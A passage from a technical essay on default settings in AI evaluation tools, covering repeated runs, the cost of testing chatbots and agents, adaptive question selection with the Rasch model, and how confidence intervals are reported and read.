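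A tool could also have no default and make the user choose. LangSmith already does this for scorers, and Databricks does it for judge models. Inspect Evals tells its contributors to have a "very good reason" for giving any setting a default value. Requiring users to choose the number of runs would make every team think about it once. It would also annoy people who only want to see whether their code works, and many of them would type 1 and never change it.

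### What five runs cost

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, but testing a chatbot can still cost very little. The figures here assume prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Prices vary widely between models, and the totals scale with them.

Suppose that for each question the chatbot reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and help pages and writes 200. The judge then reads 1,500 and writes 300. Together they cost 1.8 cents per question.

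An agent costs far more because it usually rereads its whole transcript before each step. Suppose it takes 60 steps and writes 500 tokens at each one, while the transcript grows steadily from 5,000 to 125,000 tokens. It will read 3.9 million tokens in total, and one attempt will cost about $12. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, the cost falls to about $2.

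| Test of 100 items | One run | Five runs | Five runs, every night for a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | $1.80 | $9 | $270 |
| Agent, with the discount | $200 | $1,000 | $29,000 |
| Agent, without the discount | $1,200 | $6,100 | $182,000 |

The chatbot team would save only $7 by accepting the default of a single run, less than the cost of a few minutes of a developer's time, so cost is a poor reason for this team to keep that default. The agent team does have to consider whether more runs are worth the cost, especially if it tests every night.

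A single default for both kinds of product will therefore suit one of them badly. A tool could run a few items, estimate the price of the full test, and repeat each item five times only if the total stays below a limit, such as $20. No tool in the earlier comparison documents a default like this, but it would give the cheap test more runs without surprising anyone with a large bill.

Choosing questions more carefully is another way to save money. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, added adaptive testing to HELM. It uses the Rasch model, which gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

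chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A question is most informative about a model that has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, so the tool keeps choosing questions near that point. Truong and colleagues found that on one dataset, estimated ability and the ordinary average score correlated at 0.99 and ranked the models identically.

This works well for public benchmarks, where many models have already answered the questions and their difficulty is known. A company with 100 new questions and one chatbot has no such history. It can still apply the principle by dropping some of the questions that every version of the chatbot answers correctly, as long as it keeps enough of them to notice if an old problem returns.

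### The case against heavier defaults

Single runs suit early debugging. A developer who has just changed a prompt wants to know within a minute whether the chatbot still works, and five runs would cost more and often take longer. NAAIMES recommends starting with small runs and labeling each log as a debugging, development or final run. A tool could use these labels to set the default number of runs, with one for debugging and several for a final result. This would work only if teams labeled their runs honestly, and a team that liked its debugging score could still report it.

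Repeating questions can also use up money that could pay for running new ones. If a team has unused questions, it would get a better estimate for the same money by running each of those once than by following a default of five runs per question.

The objection is much weaker when questions are expensive. With the run noise that Zhou and colleagues measured, repeating questions becomes worthwhile once a new question costs more than about 3.5 replies, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 replies. Five runs still work well if the cost is far from that figure. The interval is 1.3% wider than with the best number of runs if questions cost ten times as much, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much. A team that pays $2 per question and 2 cents per reply is close to the ideal for five runs. An agent team that pays $50 per task and $2 per attempt would do best with two or three, or about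 five if its agent's results vary as much between runs as those of some of the weaker agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

A more serious problem is that a default interval can give false assurance. It makes a score look more scientific but, as Inspect Evals warns, doesn't show whether the judge's standards differ from those of human experts.

A carelessly chosen formula can make this worse. Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs of each problem as if the results were independent. For the median model, this made the interval about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about the 99 problems tested. NIST likewise says that no single formula suits every evaluation and that evaluators have to choose one that fits their goal.

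The best reply is to label the interval with the claim it supports, as in "for questions like these, if the judge is right". Removing the interval would hide the sampling noise without making the judge more accurate. It is unknown whether people read such labels, and a team that sees the same caveat on every screen may soon stop noticing it.

Users may ignore the interval too. LM Evaluation Harness prints a standard error beside each score, but a researcher can easily copy the score into a paper and omit the standard error. Many people who compare two intervals will wrongly conclude that an overlap means no difference. A tool can avoid both problems by changing its verdict instead of adding another number. If Braintrust called a version an "Improvement" only when the paired interval excluded zero, even users who know no statistics would see fewer false improvements. They would also see many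 more ties, including some for versions that are better, so the tool should show how large a gain the test could have missed.

Changing a default can break comparisons with older results. In October 2026, UK AISI changed how Inspect orders text and images in some prompts and warned that scores might shift when users reran their tests. Adding an interval or a paired test avoids this risk because it doesn't change the score. Extra runs don't change the expected score either, provided the tool averages them, so a team could compare this month's five-run result with last month's single run. A new default judge or extraction rule is riskier, and a team that adopts one should rerun the old version of its system under the new settings before comparing it with the new version.
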